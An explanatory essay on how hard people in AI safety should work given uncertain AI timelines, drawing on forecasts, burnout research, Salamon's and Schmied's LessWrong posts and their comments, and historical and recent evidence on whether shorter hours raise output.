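# Proposals for Sustainable Urgency in AI Safety Work

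## What sustainable urgency means and why it is proposed

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in it study how to make AI systems do what their users intend, test what those systems can do, and advise governments on regulation. Many worry most about a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, such as losing control of an AI system far more capable than people. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how the warnings from this small community have become more urgent. Its members once put the worst dangers perhaps a decade away, but many now put them within the next few years.

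Sustainable urgency means working hard on AI safety at a pace, and in a state of mind, that a person could keep up even if the danger took much longer to arrive than they fear. It is proposed as a response to the pressure on people who believe that AI may soon become dangerous. They do not know how much time they have, and they think the consequences of being too late could be irreversible, so giving up evenings, weekends and holidays can seem like the least they could do. People who propose sustainable urgency generally accept that the danger may be close, but they dispute that this is a reason to work as if it certainly is.

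### Timelines as spreads of probability

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will transform the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the global rate of technological progress. He picks that threshold because most plans need to produce results before the world reaches it, and those that mature afterwards will probably run into severe disruption.

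A single year is a poor way to state such an estimate. Consider an invented forecaster who, in December 2026, spreads her probability like this:

| Arrival of transformative AI | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 75% |
| 2041–2055 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2055 | 10% | 100% |

Her forecast for transformative AI peaks in 2028, the most likely single year, but she gives only a 28% chance that it will have arrived by the end of that year. Her median is the end of 2030. Her 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2055. These dates are far apart because transformative AI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive decades from now. Each year in the 2030s looks unlikely on its own, but the years after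 2030 together hold half of the probability.

Real forecasts have the same shape. Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and was lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI takeover. He is known for short timelines, which means expecting transformative AI within a few years, while long timelines mean expecting it only after a decade or more. Forethought reproduces a distribution he gave earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord, whose own median for transformative AI is 2038, recommends "broad timelines", which means taking both early and late arrival seriously.

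### Forecasts in late 2026

At the end of 2026, forecasts for advanced AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people, fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. Forethought shows that the users' combined estimate still covers a very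 wide range of dates. Ord's example of long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a survey of academic researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which analysed 1,580 responses from December 2024. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but their 50% date for the automation of every occupation was 2098.

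That last gap of 56 years within one survey suggests that a good part of the spread comes from wording. The rest is disagreement about the evidence, which changes quickly. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, a shift of more than a year in about three months. In November, Eli Lifland, one of his co-authors, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

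Much of the November shift goes back to an investigation in which four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded that AI progress there was running at roughly twice its earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's range was wide, about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic's rival OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own progress.

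Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, endorsed METR's findings but later grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. He points out that the findings concern AI speeding up AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that beats experts at everything. He also suspects extra computing power for experiments explains a good share of the acceleration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can handle in messy real work are much shorter than influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

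Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it too, but by less. Eighteen months is too short to test a forecast for 2045, but the result is some reason to distrust confident forecasts of late dates.

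None of this gives a year that a person could safely plan their life around. Even by the AI Futures Project's November numbers, there is a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will not arrive before 2028.

### Burnout, slack and sprints

The World Health Organization defines burnout more narrowly than everyday speech, which uses the word for almost any kind of tiredness with work. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) describes a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. It has three dimensions: exhaustion; growing mental distance from the job, or cynicism about it; and reduced effectiveness at work. WHO classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

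The definition does not mention hours. Long hours may contribute to burnout, but a person can work sixty hours a week without becoming cynical or ineffective, or burn out on forty. Burnout is also distinct from anxiety, adjustment disorders, and mood disorders such as depression, which the American Medical Association advises ruling out before calling something burnout. The WHO restricts the term to work, which matters more in AI safety than in most fields because the subject itself is frightening. Kokotajlo wrote in November that he was "scared, sad, and angry" about his own forecast, and Tadepalli mentions people who posted that METR's findings made them feel physically ill. Such fear can continue outside work and would persist if they changed jobs. Shorter hours might do little for it, so a proposal that treats all distress among AI safety workers as overwork will probably fail to address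 some of it.

Slack is time and attention a person has not committed to any task. It leaves room to notice that a project has stopped making sense, think about why, and change course. A steady pace is a level of effort a person can keep up indefinitely, and a sprint is effort above that level. Sprints tend to use up slack first, since skipping an afternoon of reflection does no visible harm that week.

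Whether a sprint produces more work than a steady pace depends on when the race ends, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a researcher starts in January 2027 and can either hold a steady pace or work 30% above it for 18 months. Suppose too that burnout after the sprint stops her work entirely for a year, and that she then returns to the steady pace. By mid-2028 the sprint has produced 1.95 years' worth of work, compared with 1.5 at the steady pace. The steady pace catches up just before the end of 2028, and from mid-2029 it stays ahead by more than half a year's work. Given the probabilities in the table above, the sprint produces more work by the end of the race in about 28% of cases and less in the rest.

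Sprinting may still be the better choice, because work may matter more if AI comes early. The usual term for this is leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if transformative AI arrives at a given time. In the example, the sprint becomes the better bet only if leverage is nearly six times as high for arrival by the end of 2028 as for later arrival. The inputs are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. A forecaster who put 90% of her probability on 2027 and 2028 would favour the sprint, and so would someone who needed only a month to recover. The example shows that the dispute depends on how likely early arrival is, how much higher leverage is in that case, and how badly a sprint sets back the person who attempts it.

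### Four kinds of proposal

The proposals fall into four kinds, though many writers combine them. One is to work at a pace that would still be tolerable after five or ten years. Its proponents consider it a mistake to treat the work as a sprint when nobody can say how long it will last. They accept short bursts of more intense work if these have an end date and are followed by recovery.

Another proposal is to plan for the possibility that AI takes longer than expected. A person who expects the decisive period to come within two years will avoid projects that need five years to produce results, which rules out most doctorates, books, new research fields and new organisations. Ord, writing for Forethought, argues that such projects can do a great deal of good if AI takes longer, partly because their effects compound. A related proposal is to build general capacities, which are the health,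 skills, friendships, trust and knowledge that help with many possible problems. These take time to build, but they remain useful if a forecast proves too early or too late.

A third group of writers wants to protect rest and life outside work. Some defend rest as a means to better work, especially when the work consists of judgement and a tired person may not notice their own errors. Others hold that family, friendship and pleasure matter in themselves, whether or not they raise output. Evidence that people produce less when they work fewer hours would weaken only the first defence.

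Under the fourth kind of proposal, leaders would keep a tone that is both calm and serious. Prominent people in a small field shape what others see as a normal reaction. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking in a personal capacity, as saying there is a "reasonable chance" of living in a world where a disaster kills very large numbers of people within six months. If he is right, softening the message would mislead people who need to act on it. Supporters of the proposal therefore have to show that a leader can be calm without understating the danger.

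Most of these proposals first appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, or on the Effective Altruism Forum, a similar site for a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Registered users vote posts up or down, and established users' votes count for more. A post's score therefore reflects how much the readers who voted liked it. It does not measure whether the argument is correct, what the wider field thinks, or whether anyone worked differently afterwards.

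### The case for not holding back

The opposing view follows from premises that many advocates of a steady pace share. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, the world will be badly prepared and few people will have worked on the problem. An extra month of work could therefore make more difference in that case than in a future with decades of further research. This is the argument for hedging, or giving an early date more effort than its probability alone warrants. Saving health and energy for 2035 also does little for the cause if the outcome is settled in 2028. And some of the work must be done in sequence, so a larger workforce later cannot make up for a slow start now.

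Lifland and colleagues conclude that it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi says they are somewhat too confident about 2027, but he still thinks a plan is not good if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when events take longer. He has felt this urgency himself. Back from a holiday in late November, he gave thanks in *AI #196* for having finally taken "a real vacation", but after seeing how much had happened while he was away, he wondered whether he would ever dare to take another.

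The objection is stronger against some proposals than others. A doctorate that ends in 2031 may contribute very little if transformative AI arrives in 2028, so the objection counts heavily there. It is much weaker against a night's sleep, because a researcher who skips it may do worse work the next day, whenever transformative AI arrives.

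## When an emergency justifies giving up ordinary life

Giving up exercise, friends and hobbies for three years is much harder to recover from than skipping one night's sleep to meet a deadline, but people who believe that AI is an emergency sometimes do it without asking when they will have to make up for it. Anna Salamon, who had worked on AI safety since at least 2009, kept hearing from people who had put parts of their normal lives on hold for this reason. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) accepts that AI may well kill us. She argues that what people should change about their lives in response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well anyone knows what to do about it.

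### Borrowing from the future

A person can temporarily get more done on one task by using up things they will need later. Salamon's examples include skipping meals and sleep, giving up exercise, running up credit card debt and calling in favours from friends. She describes this as borrowing from the future, and her first principle is that whether it makes sense depends on the time-scale. Someone who has to achieve as much as possible in the next five hours may do well to stay up, but someone who has a year should probably get their usual sleep tonight.

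Each resource has its own time-scale, though Salamon gives no figures. Lost sleep probably harms a researcher's work the next day, while a neglected friendship may last for months before it fails. The principle is therefore more permissive than it first sounds. A person who is sure that an emergency will last two years could neglect a good deal and still benefit overall, as long as they kept sleeping.

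The sprinter in the earlier example recovered fully after a year off. In a second invented example, she never does. A steady worker produces 1 unit of work a year. The sprinter produces 1.3 units a year for two years, then wears herself out and produces 0.5 a year after that. After two years she leads by 2.6 units to 2. The steady worker catches up 3.2 years from the start, when both have produced 3.2 units, and after ten years he leads by 10 to 6.6.

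Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the work ends after two years, because transformative AI has arrived, and an 80% chance that it ends after ten. The sprint gains 0.6 units in the early case and loses 3.4 in the late one. Weighted by their probabilities, these come to a gain of 0.12 and a loss of 2.72. Sprinting pays only if a unit of work is worth about 23 times as much in the early case as in the late one. The result changes a great deal if the sprinter suffers less lasting damage:

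| Sprinter's yearly output after the sprint | Her total after ten years (steady worker: 10) | She is ahead until | Early work must be worth, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 3.2 years | 23 times as much |
| 0.7 | 8.2 | 4 years | 12 times as much |
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 8 years | 1.3 times as much |

If her output drops to 0.5 for just one year and then returns to 1, she finishes the ten years with 10.1 units, and the sprint is better in both cases. Permanent damage may also be a risk rather than a certainty. If some sprinters fall to 0.5 for good and the rest go straight back to 1, the sprint is still better on average as long as the chance of a permanent fall is below about 19%, even if early work is worth no more than late work.

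Two people can have the same AI timeline and still disagree about sprinting, because one expects to recover afterward and the other does not. They disagree about how long the damage lasts, and Salamon has little evidence on that. She writes that many people told her they had lost the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests after getting involved in AI safety or effective altruism. When a commenter asked how many, she could name five who had said so unprompted, and guessed at about twenty more. She reports that it happened to her too, "for many long years", which is at least some evidence that the loss can persist. But she had no comparison with people who worked as hard on something else.

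### Acting without a map

Salamon's second principle is that people without an accurate idea of how to solve a problem should mostly hold on to their general capacities, even if the problem is very important and time is short. She contrasts this with the example of someone who knows they will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage. Working over-long hours at a mind-numbing job could make sense for them, even if it leaves them stupid, because they know exactly how the money will solve the problem. Without that knowledge, she argues, people cannot tell which narrow effort will matter, and their health, skill and curiosity are more likely to be useful than whatever they would get by giving them up.

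Salamon says that her view of AI risk rests more on this principle than on the first. She guessed that the period of highest risk could be anywhere from a couple of years to more than thirty years away. The first principle implies opposite advice at the two ends of that range, while the second implies the same advice throughout. For all she knew, most people who were burning themselves out on a particular path might contribute at least as much by building general capacities, even over five years. Her position therefore depends less on forecasts. The AI Futures Project's shift towards 2027 is a serious problem for anyone who defends ordinary life on the ground that AI is decades away, but it doesn't weaken Salamon's main argument unless people have also learned what to do.

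Some jobs in AI safety have clearer tasks than others. METR's investigators at Anthropic had a fairly definite question and a limited time to answer it. A person choosing a research direction for the next three years knows much less about what needs to be done. Salamon's principle applies more strongly to that person than to the investigators, so it cannot set one working pattern for the whole field.

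The commenter TekhneMakre drew a different lesson from the same ignorance. If nobody knows what to do and time is short, people may need to get better at philosophy, and the philosophy "that happens by itself might be too slow". TekhneMakre compared this to a software project whose programmers have the wrong theory of the program, so more programming won't help. This limits what Salamon's principle can show, because poor understanding is a reason to avoid rushing ahead with one plan, but it could equally be a reason to work very hard on understanding the problem better.

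Ben Pace, another commenter, doubted that ordinary life builds capacities. He thought most of it consists of things that make people happy in the moment or raise their standing among friends, such as texting and watching videos. Someone could drop much of that without becoming less capable. Salamon partly anticipates this objection by describing what people do when they feel "free" and "unstuck", including reading varied books, learning crafts and making friends. But these activities are more industrious than much of ordinary life, and her principle gives less protection to pastimes like watching television.

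The commenter steven0461 asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or motorcycle repair could do more good than another hour thinking about AI risk. Salamon never supplied that calculation. Rob Bensinger complained that her post seemed to push readers in one direction instead of setting out the balance she thought best. She candidly replied that weighing trade-offs makes sense for short crises that are reasonably well understood, and that elsewhere she relies on something closer to deep intuition, which gives a sceptic little to test.

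### What to keep, and how to tell

Salamon lists resources that she would like people to have as AI approaches:

- justified trust in one another's words, and the integrity to tell the truth under pain or fear
- practice at finishing varied projects, including films, books and buildings, and at getting things done in groups
- deep knowledge of science and engineering, including machine learning
- an understanding of the wider culture
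- "spiritual health", by which she means the ability to love, laugh, hope and form deep friendships
- time, in the sense of AI and chip manufacture being less advanced than they might have been

She notes that wanting machine-learning skill conflicts somewhat with wanting more time, presumably because the same skill can speed up AI. The items also take very different amounts of time to become useful. Honesty between colleagues can help this month, whereas deep scientific knowledge takes years to acquire. If timelines are short, keeping an existing capacity is therefore easier to justify than starting to build a new one, so Salamon's second principle depends more on timelines than it appears to.

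Salamon does not think people should carry on as if nothing had happened. An emergency can also be a "wake-up call" that frees someone from complacency and accumulated obligations, as a brush with death sometimes does. They might find courage, face a minor conflict, or try research that could surprise them. Burnout can look similar from outside, since both suddenly change how someone lives, but Salamon says their effects on long-term capacities are nearly opposite. After a wake-up call, a person exercises, studies and keeps a home that is good for them. Someone burning out may live on stimulants in a house nobody would want to live in, and say they have no time for textbooks.

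Friends and managers can look for this, though the person concerned may find it harder to see. James Lucassen described a "Reverse Marshmallow Test", named after the experiment in which children resist one sweet now to get two later. Overwork feels virtuous at first to someone proud of their self-discipline, and the harm comes later. Pace wrote in a later review that emergencies attract him because every move is forced, which spares him awkward choices. If many people share that attraction, a feeling of clarity is poor evidence that they have woken up.

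Salamon also suspects that claims of emergency spread partly because urgency makes people pass them on before thinking them through. She suggests treating a message that demands urgent sacrifice a little like a request for money. As she says, spreading this way does not make a claim false, and only the evidence about AI can settle whether the danger is near.

### Sixty hours or thirty-five

A commenter named Buck made the best case for accepting a high rate of burnout. He argued that some people are good enough to be hired if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Such a person might do the most good in expectation by trying 60, even if they burned out and left the field permanently. This would be especially true if many more people would join the field later, because each person's later work would then matter less. He said he was very unconfident about this.

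Salamon agreed that he would be right if AI safety were one engineering project and each person mattered to it for only a year or two, but she thought the real situation differed in several ways. New researchers can expect to be more productive in two years, which roughly offsets the growth of the field. Missing one job does not reduce anyone's contribution to zero, and hiring a person just above the bar adds only the difference between them and the next candidate. Above all, the work is subtle and needs people who notice when a project has stopped making sense and will backtrack even if they lose face. She expected people who average 35 hours a week to do this more.

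Salamon had made Buck's bet herself. In 2009 she decided she needed to work hard for only five years, or perhaps ten, because by then she would be a negligible part of the effort. Thirteen years later she thought she still was not negligible. Her experience shows how a sprint can outlast the forecast that justified it, though one case cannot show that the bet is usually bad. If the sprinter in the illustration had started when Salamon's post appeared in July 2022, she would have fallen behind the steady worker in the autumn of 2025.

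Salamon argued that AI was probably more than five years away. That part of her reply is weaker now that some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but her point about subtle work does not depend on the date. She also thought the work would suffer if people kept to 35 hours a week by shutting out how much the problem matters, so she did not treat short hours as good in themselves. A third commenter, Nisan, proposed trying many jobs to find one where 60 hours a week is bearable, which would test a person's limits at less risk than Buck's plan.

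Shmi, also commenting on Salamon's post, compared the work to a marathon of unknown length. Shmi argued that people have to pace themselves because they don't know when transformative AI will arrive, how much work safety requires, or whether safety is achievable. A sprint would make sense if they knew they had five years to do ten years' worth of work. Shmi also wondered whether someone was playing down this uncertainty to keep up the sense of urgency, but the exchange contains no evidence of that.

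The comparison is apt, but a marathon runner who collapses halfway gets no credit for the first half, whereas a researcher's early results still count, so some front-loading is reasonable. Suppose the work is equally likely to end in any year it reaches, and let *q* be the chance that it lasts longer than two years. The sprinter's expected output is then 1.3(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q* times the steady worker's. Sprinting produces more only if the chance of an end within two years is above 62.5%. If the sprinter's later output falls only to 0.9 of the steady worker's, rather than 0.5, the threshold drops to 25%. Someone who puts the chance of an end within two years at 50% should therefore sprint if her later output would fall to 0.9, but pace herself if it would fall to 0.5.

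### Schmied's argument for trying less hard

All these calculations assume that more work does more good. Elias Schmied (2026), in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, questions that assumption. By trying hard he means working very hard, pushing oneself to the brink and being intensely goal-directed. His argument runs as follows:

1. People are very unsure whether their work does more good than harm.
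2. They should therefore guard their judgement closely, so that they do not do harm in expectation.
3. Trying hard distorts judgement, because it encourages motivated reasoning (bending evidence towards a welcome conclusion) and leaves less slack for reflection.
4. Other things being equal, they should try less hard.

He thinks this applies most strongly to longtermists, who mainly aim to improve the distant future. Someone who wants to improve people's health in the near term has less reason to doubt whether their work helps or harms. Schmied sees Salamon's post as one of the closest predecessors of his own, but reads her as assuming that real safety work is good and only hard to find. He thinks people with a poor understanding of the situation could do harm.

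For the first premise, he lists ways safety work might backfire. Bad regulation could make matters worse or raise the risk of war between great powers, activism could turn people against the cause, and weak safety research could create false confidence. He is sceptical of several of these worries. His most concrete example is that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which many people in the field believe sped up a dangerous race. He also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who works on AI safety and puts the odds that his actions are good at "worse than 51/49".

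If that estimate is roughly right, small losses of judgement matter a great deal. Suppose a unit of work does one unit of good with probability *p* and one unit of harm otherwise. Its expected value is then 2*p* − 1, which is only 0.02 when *p* is 51%. Working 30% more would increase the total expected value by 30%, but a fall in *p* of about a quarter of a percentage point would cancel the gain. At 90%, *p* would have to fall by about nine points. Schmied's argument is therefore strong for someone who thinks their work is about as likely to do harm as good, but weak for someone with good reason to think it helps. Even work with near-even odds can still be well worth doing if its possible benefits are much larger than its possible harms.

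The second premise depends on reflection improving the odds. Schmied concedes that his worries are very hard to evaluate, and that nobody gets direct feedback on how they affect the long-term future. A person could take a free afternoon every week to reflect and still learn nothing about whether their work helps. Schmied's partial answer is that people can at least keep their plans easy to correct.

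One commenter doubted that each individual needs good judgement, since in court the prosecution and defence both argue for conclusions assigned in advance, and the better argument may still win. Schmied replied that a group without feedback has nothing to force bad ideas out, the way poor sales force a business to change. He added that the most influential people tend to be among the hardest workers, so if trying hard does distort judgement, their errors would spread furthest.

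The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least support. In a footnote to the central sentence, Schmied says that the effect is well known in psychology and that the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the sentence, but he cites no study. The premise also combines two mechanisms that call for different remedies. Long hours plausibly use up slack, and shorter hours would restore it. Motivated reasoning seems to depend more on how much a person has staked on being right, so someone whose salary and reputation depend on a project may be just as biased at 35 hours a week.

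Schmied also speculates that wanting anything pulls a person away from neutral prediction. He draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which beliefs and desires are both expectations about the world, and on his own experience that failing to get what he wants feels much like being taken by surprise. If so, a conscious effort to be objective may not fully correct the distortion. Readers of the LessWrong copy of *A simple argument for trying less hard* disagreed about this. One answered that beliefs and wants are sharply different, because beliefs concern what is already true and wants concern what is not. Another cited the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who held that people cannot desire what they already believe to be true, which makes the two related but easy to tell apart. A third agreed with Schmied, having reached a similar view while trying to design a temperature controller.

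Even if wanting anything distorts perception, that proves little about working hours, because the distortion would also affect people who work short weeks. The remedy would be to want the outcome less. Schmied's main argument is stronger without this claim, because believing that busy people reflect less doesn't require a theory of the brain.

A commenter named Michael accepted the argument but pointed out that careful reflection is itself a form of trying hard. He suggested that people should be "rocketing in a particular pre-determined direction less hard". Schmied replied that deliberate objectivity might not have the same effect as trying less, but admitted that he was unhappy with his framing and could have been clearer about the mechanisms. Michael's version seems better because it keeps the warning about committing too firmly to one plan while letting people work hard to find out whether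 the plan is wrong. It also brings Schmied's position close to Salamon's second principle. Schmied does not say how much less anyone should try, and he allows that arguments for trying harder may outweigh his.

### How readers received the two posts

Salamon's post was popular by LessWrong's standards, with a score of 340 and about 60 comments. The site's moderators featured it, and one of them, Ruby, explained that many people needed to hear it after a sudden shift towards expecting powerful AI soon. It later placed 38th among the 161 posts that finished with a positive score in LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, which looked back at the year's 5,330 posts.

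Salamon suspected that some of this approval came from readers who took the post as a rallying cry and voted for it to take a stand against burnout. She had not wanted that response. Bensinger loved the post but thought that many people needed to hear nearly the opposite, that they are not fragile and could achieve more by using their time more purposefully. Salamon agreed that many people underestimate themselves and suspected that these are often the same people who burn out.

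Pace's review is the clearest sign that the post changed how someone thinks. He objected to it in 2022 but later gave it +9, a vote that means "extremely important". He wrote that he had begun to notice his unhealthy attraction to emergencies and now believed that real ones are much rarer than people claim. Writers were still linking to *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* in 2025 and 2026, including in two updates from CFAR, an organisation that runs workshops.

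Schmied's post drew much less attention. By August 2026 it had 41 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and 13 on LessWrong. Michael called the argument "obviously correct in retrospect", but no commenter on either site reported working differently because of it.

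## Whether rest raises output

The sprinter in the earlier calculations produced 30% more than a steady worker during her sprint. Real people who work 30% longer may gain much less, because tired people are slower and make more mistakes. If the tenth hour of the day adds half as much as the fifth, long hours are inefficient, but someone who expects transformative AI in two years may still want the extra output. Such a person can rest without losing output only if longer hours would lower the total amount they get done.

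Few workplaces vary their hours enough, and count their output well enough, to show whether rest raises output. Some British munitions factories did both during the First World War, when the army badly needed shells and the government wanted to know which working week would produce the most.

### Hours and Sunday work in the munitions factories

When war broke out in 1914, the government suspended its limits on hours in factories making war material. Men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week, according to *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014), and Sunday work returned. In September 1915 the Minister of Munitions appointed the Health of Munition Workers Committee to advise on fatigue, hours and other matters affecting workers' health and efficiency. Its members visited factories, took evidence from employers and workers, and commissioned measurements from Horace Vernon, who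 had taught physiology at Oxford and spent a vacation working in a shell factory.

The American government reprinted the Committee's early memoranda in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917). The Committee was looking for the hours that would produce the most over months or even years, so it would have rejected a schedule that raised output for one week and then exhausted the workforce.

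The Committee's first memorandum, on Sunday work, concluded that continuous labour "does not pay" except for quite short periods. The Committee later said that seven days' labour produced only six days' output. It thought that foremen and managers needed a weekly rest even more than the workers did, because they carried more responsibility and nobody could replace them. The government took the advice seriously. In January 1916 the minister, David Lloyd George, urged manufacturers to abolish Sunday work and use weekday overtime instead, according to *Controlled Munition Establishments* (1916) in New Zealand's Colonist. That May his deputy, Christopher Addison, told Parliament that the ministry was regularly acting to reduce Sunday work (Hansard, *Sunday labour*).

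The Committee's limits on weekly hours would look harsh today. In January 1916 it recommended that men average no more than 65 to 67 hours and women no more than 60. After Vernon's first measurements, it suggested that output would be highest at about 56 hours or less for men doing very heavy work, 60 for moderately heavy work and 64 for light work. By 1918 it thought that its original limits were too high and that factories could shorten hours further without losing output.

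The Committee also defended workers who held something back. It argued that if an employer set overlong, badly arranged hours, some deliberate slacking might raise output over a long period, much as a boat crew may do better on a long course if it eases off for part of it. This argument is close to the modern case for a steady pace, but the Committee had not measured the effect.

### Pencavel's estimates

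Almost a century later, Pencavel reanalysed the figures that Vernon had collected at a large factory in the Midlands, mostly in 1916. They cover four groups: 100 women turning fuze bodies, 40 women milling screw threads, 56 men sizing fuze bodies and 15 youths boring top caps. There are 122 weekly observations of average hours and output, with hours ranging from 24 to 72.5 a week. The hours exclude meals, absences and setup time. Most workers earned piece rates, so the factory had good reason to count what they made. Wartime law also banned the informal limits on output that British workers often observed in peacetime.

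Pencavel fitted curves relating output to hours. He let the general level of output differ between the four groups but assumed that extra hours affected all of them in the same way. In his most flexible version, he split the data at 49 hours, partly because the 48-hour week became common after the war and partly because other dividing points fitted less well. Below 49 hours, output was proportional to hours, so 10% more time produced about 10% more output, but from 49 hours upwards it produced only about 1.7% more.

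For these longer weeks, one of his estimates is that output equals its level at 49 hours plus 126.089*h* − 4.533*h*², where *h* is the number of hours above 49. The units are those of an index that averages about 6,300 a week. If output is strictly proportional to hours up to 49, a 49-hour week produces about 6,180 units, and the longer weeks work out as follows:

| Hours worked in the week | Total output | Output per hour | Change from one more hour |
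|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 6,180 | 126 | +126 |
| 56 | 6,840 | 122 | +63 |
| 63 | 7,060 | 112 | about 0 |
| 70 | 6,830 | 98 | −64 |

Each extra hour adds less output after 49 hours, but total output keeps rising until about 63. At 56 hours, another hour adds only half as much as it did at 49, which is still worthwhile for someone who cares only about total output. Working 70 hours produces slightly less than working 56, because workers gain about 220 units by going from 56 to 63 hours and lose slightly more than that by going on to 70.

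The fall in output beyond 63 hours is less certain than the slowdown before it. Pencavel's other equations put the peak anywhere from 64 to 68 hours, and few of the observed weeks were that long. He prefers the more cautious conclusion that output changes little with hours above 60. His estimates also do not fully support the Committee's belief that hours could keep falling without reducing output. Cutting a 70-hour week to 56 would not have reduced output, but cutting a 60-hour week to 49 would have lowered it by about 12%.

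Pencavel found that output was about 10% lower in weeks without a day off than in weeks of the same length with Sunday off. On these estimates, a group working eight-hour days would raise its output by less than 2% by adding a Sunday to its 48-hour week, which is nearly what the Committee had claimed. A group working ten-hour days would go from 60 hours to 70, and its output would fall by about 600 units, or 7 to 8%. This drop is the best evidence in the munitions records that people can get more done by working less.

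Some of the apparent harm from long hours in the table came from the missing rest day, because longer weeks more often included Sunday work. When Pencavel accounts for Sunday work, the peak moves from 63 hours to 68.

One of his comparisons needs correcting for this reason. He writes that 48 hours over six days would have produced 1.4% more than 70 hours over seven, but the coefficients in his table imply that the 70-hour week would have produced about 10% more. He seems to have subtracted the Sunday loss from a curve he had estimated without separating out that loss, so he counted part of it twice. The munitions data therefore do not show that a 48-hour week produces more than a 70-hour one.

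Other munitions records show less sign of fatigue. Ethel Osborne, who investigated factories for the Committee, recorded the hours and output of 43 women doing what she considered the hardest job in shell-making, working on forgings that could weigh about 140 pounds. They had one day off a week and worked between 25 and 63 hours. Most worked less than 49 hours, but a quarter worked 58 or more. Pencavel found that output rose roughly in line with hours across the whole range. But Osborne was comparing different women, so those who worked the longest hours may have been the strongest. She also counted the shells made in each hour of the day. Hourly output rose for the first four to six hours and then declined, but the last hour of a shift still added to the total.

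The data could understate the harm from long hours. Workers who fell ill from overwork dropped out of the figures, and patriotism may have helped the others push through fatigue. A weekly comparison also misses harm that appears later. Pencavel's follow-up, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), examined neighbouring weeks and argued that a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next one begins. None of these records could show the damage in the sprint examples, where a person produces less for years.

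### The four-day-week trial

The best-known recent evidence comes from offices, where people already worked far less than munitions workers did. In July 2025 Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and two colleagues published a six-month trial of a four-day workweek in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It included 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Dolan (2025) reports in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* that most organisations were in professional services or the non-profit sector and that most participants had degrees. These workplaces resemble AI safety organisations much more than munitions factories do in those respects.

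Employees kept their full pay and aimed to work 80% of their usual hours. Before starting, each organisation had about eight weeks to reorganise its work, for instance by dropping unnecessary meetings. The researchers surveyed staff before the trial and again after six months. For comparison, they also surveyed 285 employees at 12 companies that had shown interest in the trial but did not take part.

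The most detailed account of the figures is Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?*, a summary by a company that sells scheduling software. The average week fell from about 39 hours to 34, a cut of 13% rather than the intended 20%. Burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a five-point scale but barely changed in the comparison group, from 2.90 to 2.94. Job satisfaction and self-rated mental and physical health also improved. Twelve months after the start, all of these were still better than before the trial, which makes it less likely that the gains came only from novelty.

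Fan and her colleagues also looked for explanations for the improvement. People reported less fatigue and fewer sleep problems, and their ratings of their own "work ability" rose from 7.04 to 7.83 out of ten. These changes statistically accounted for part of the link between shorter hours and well-being.

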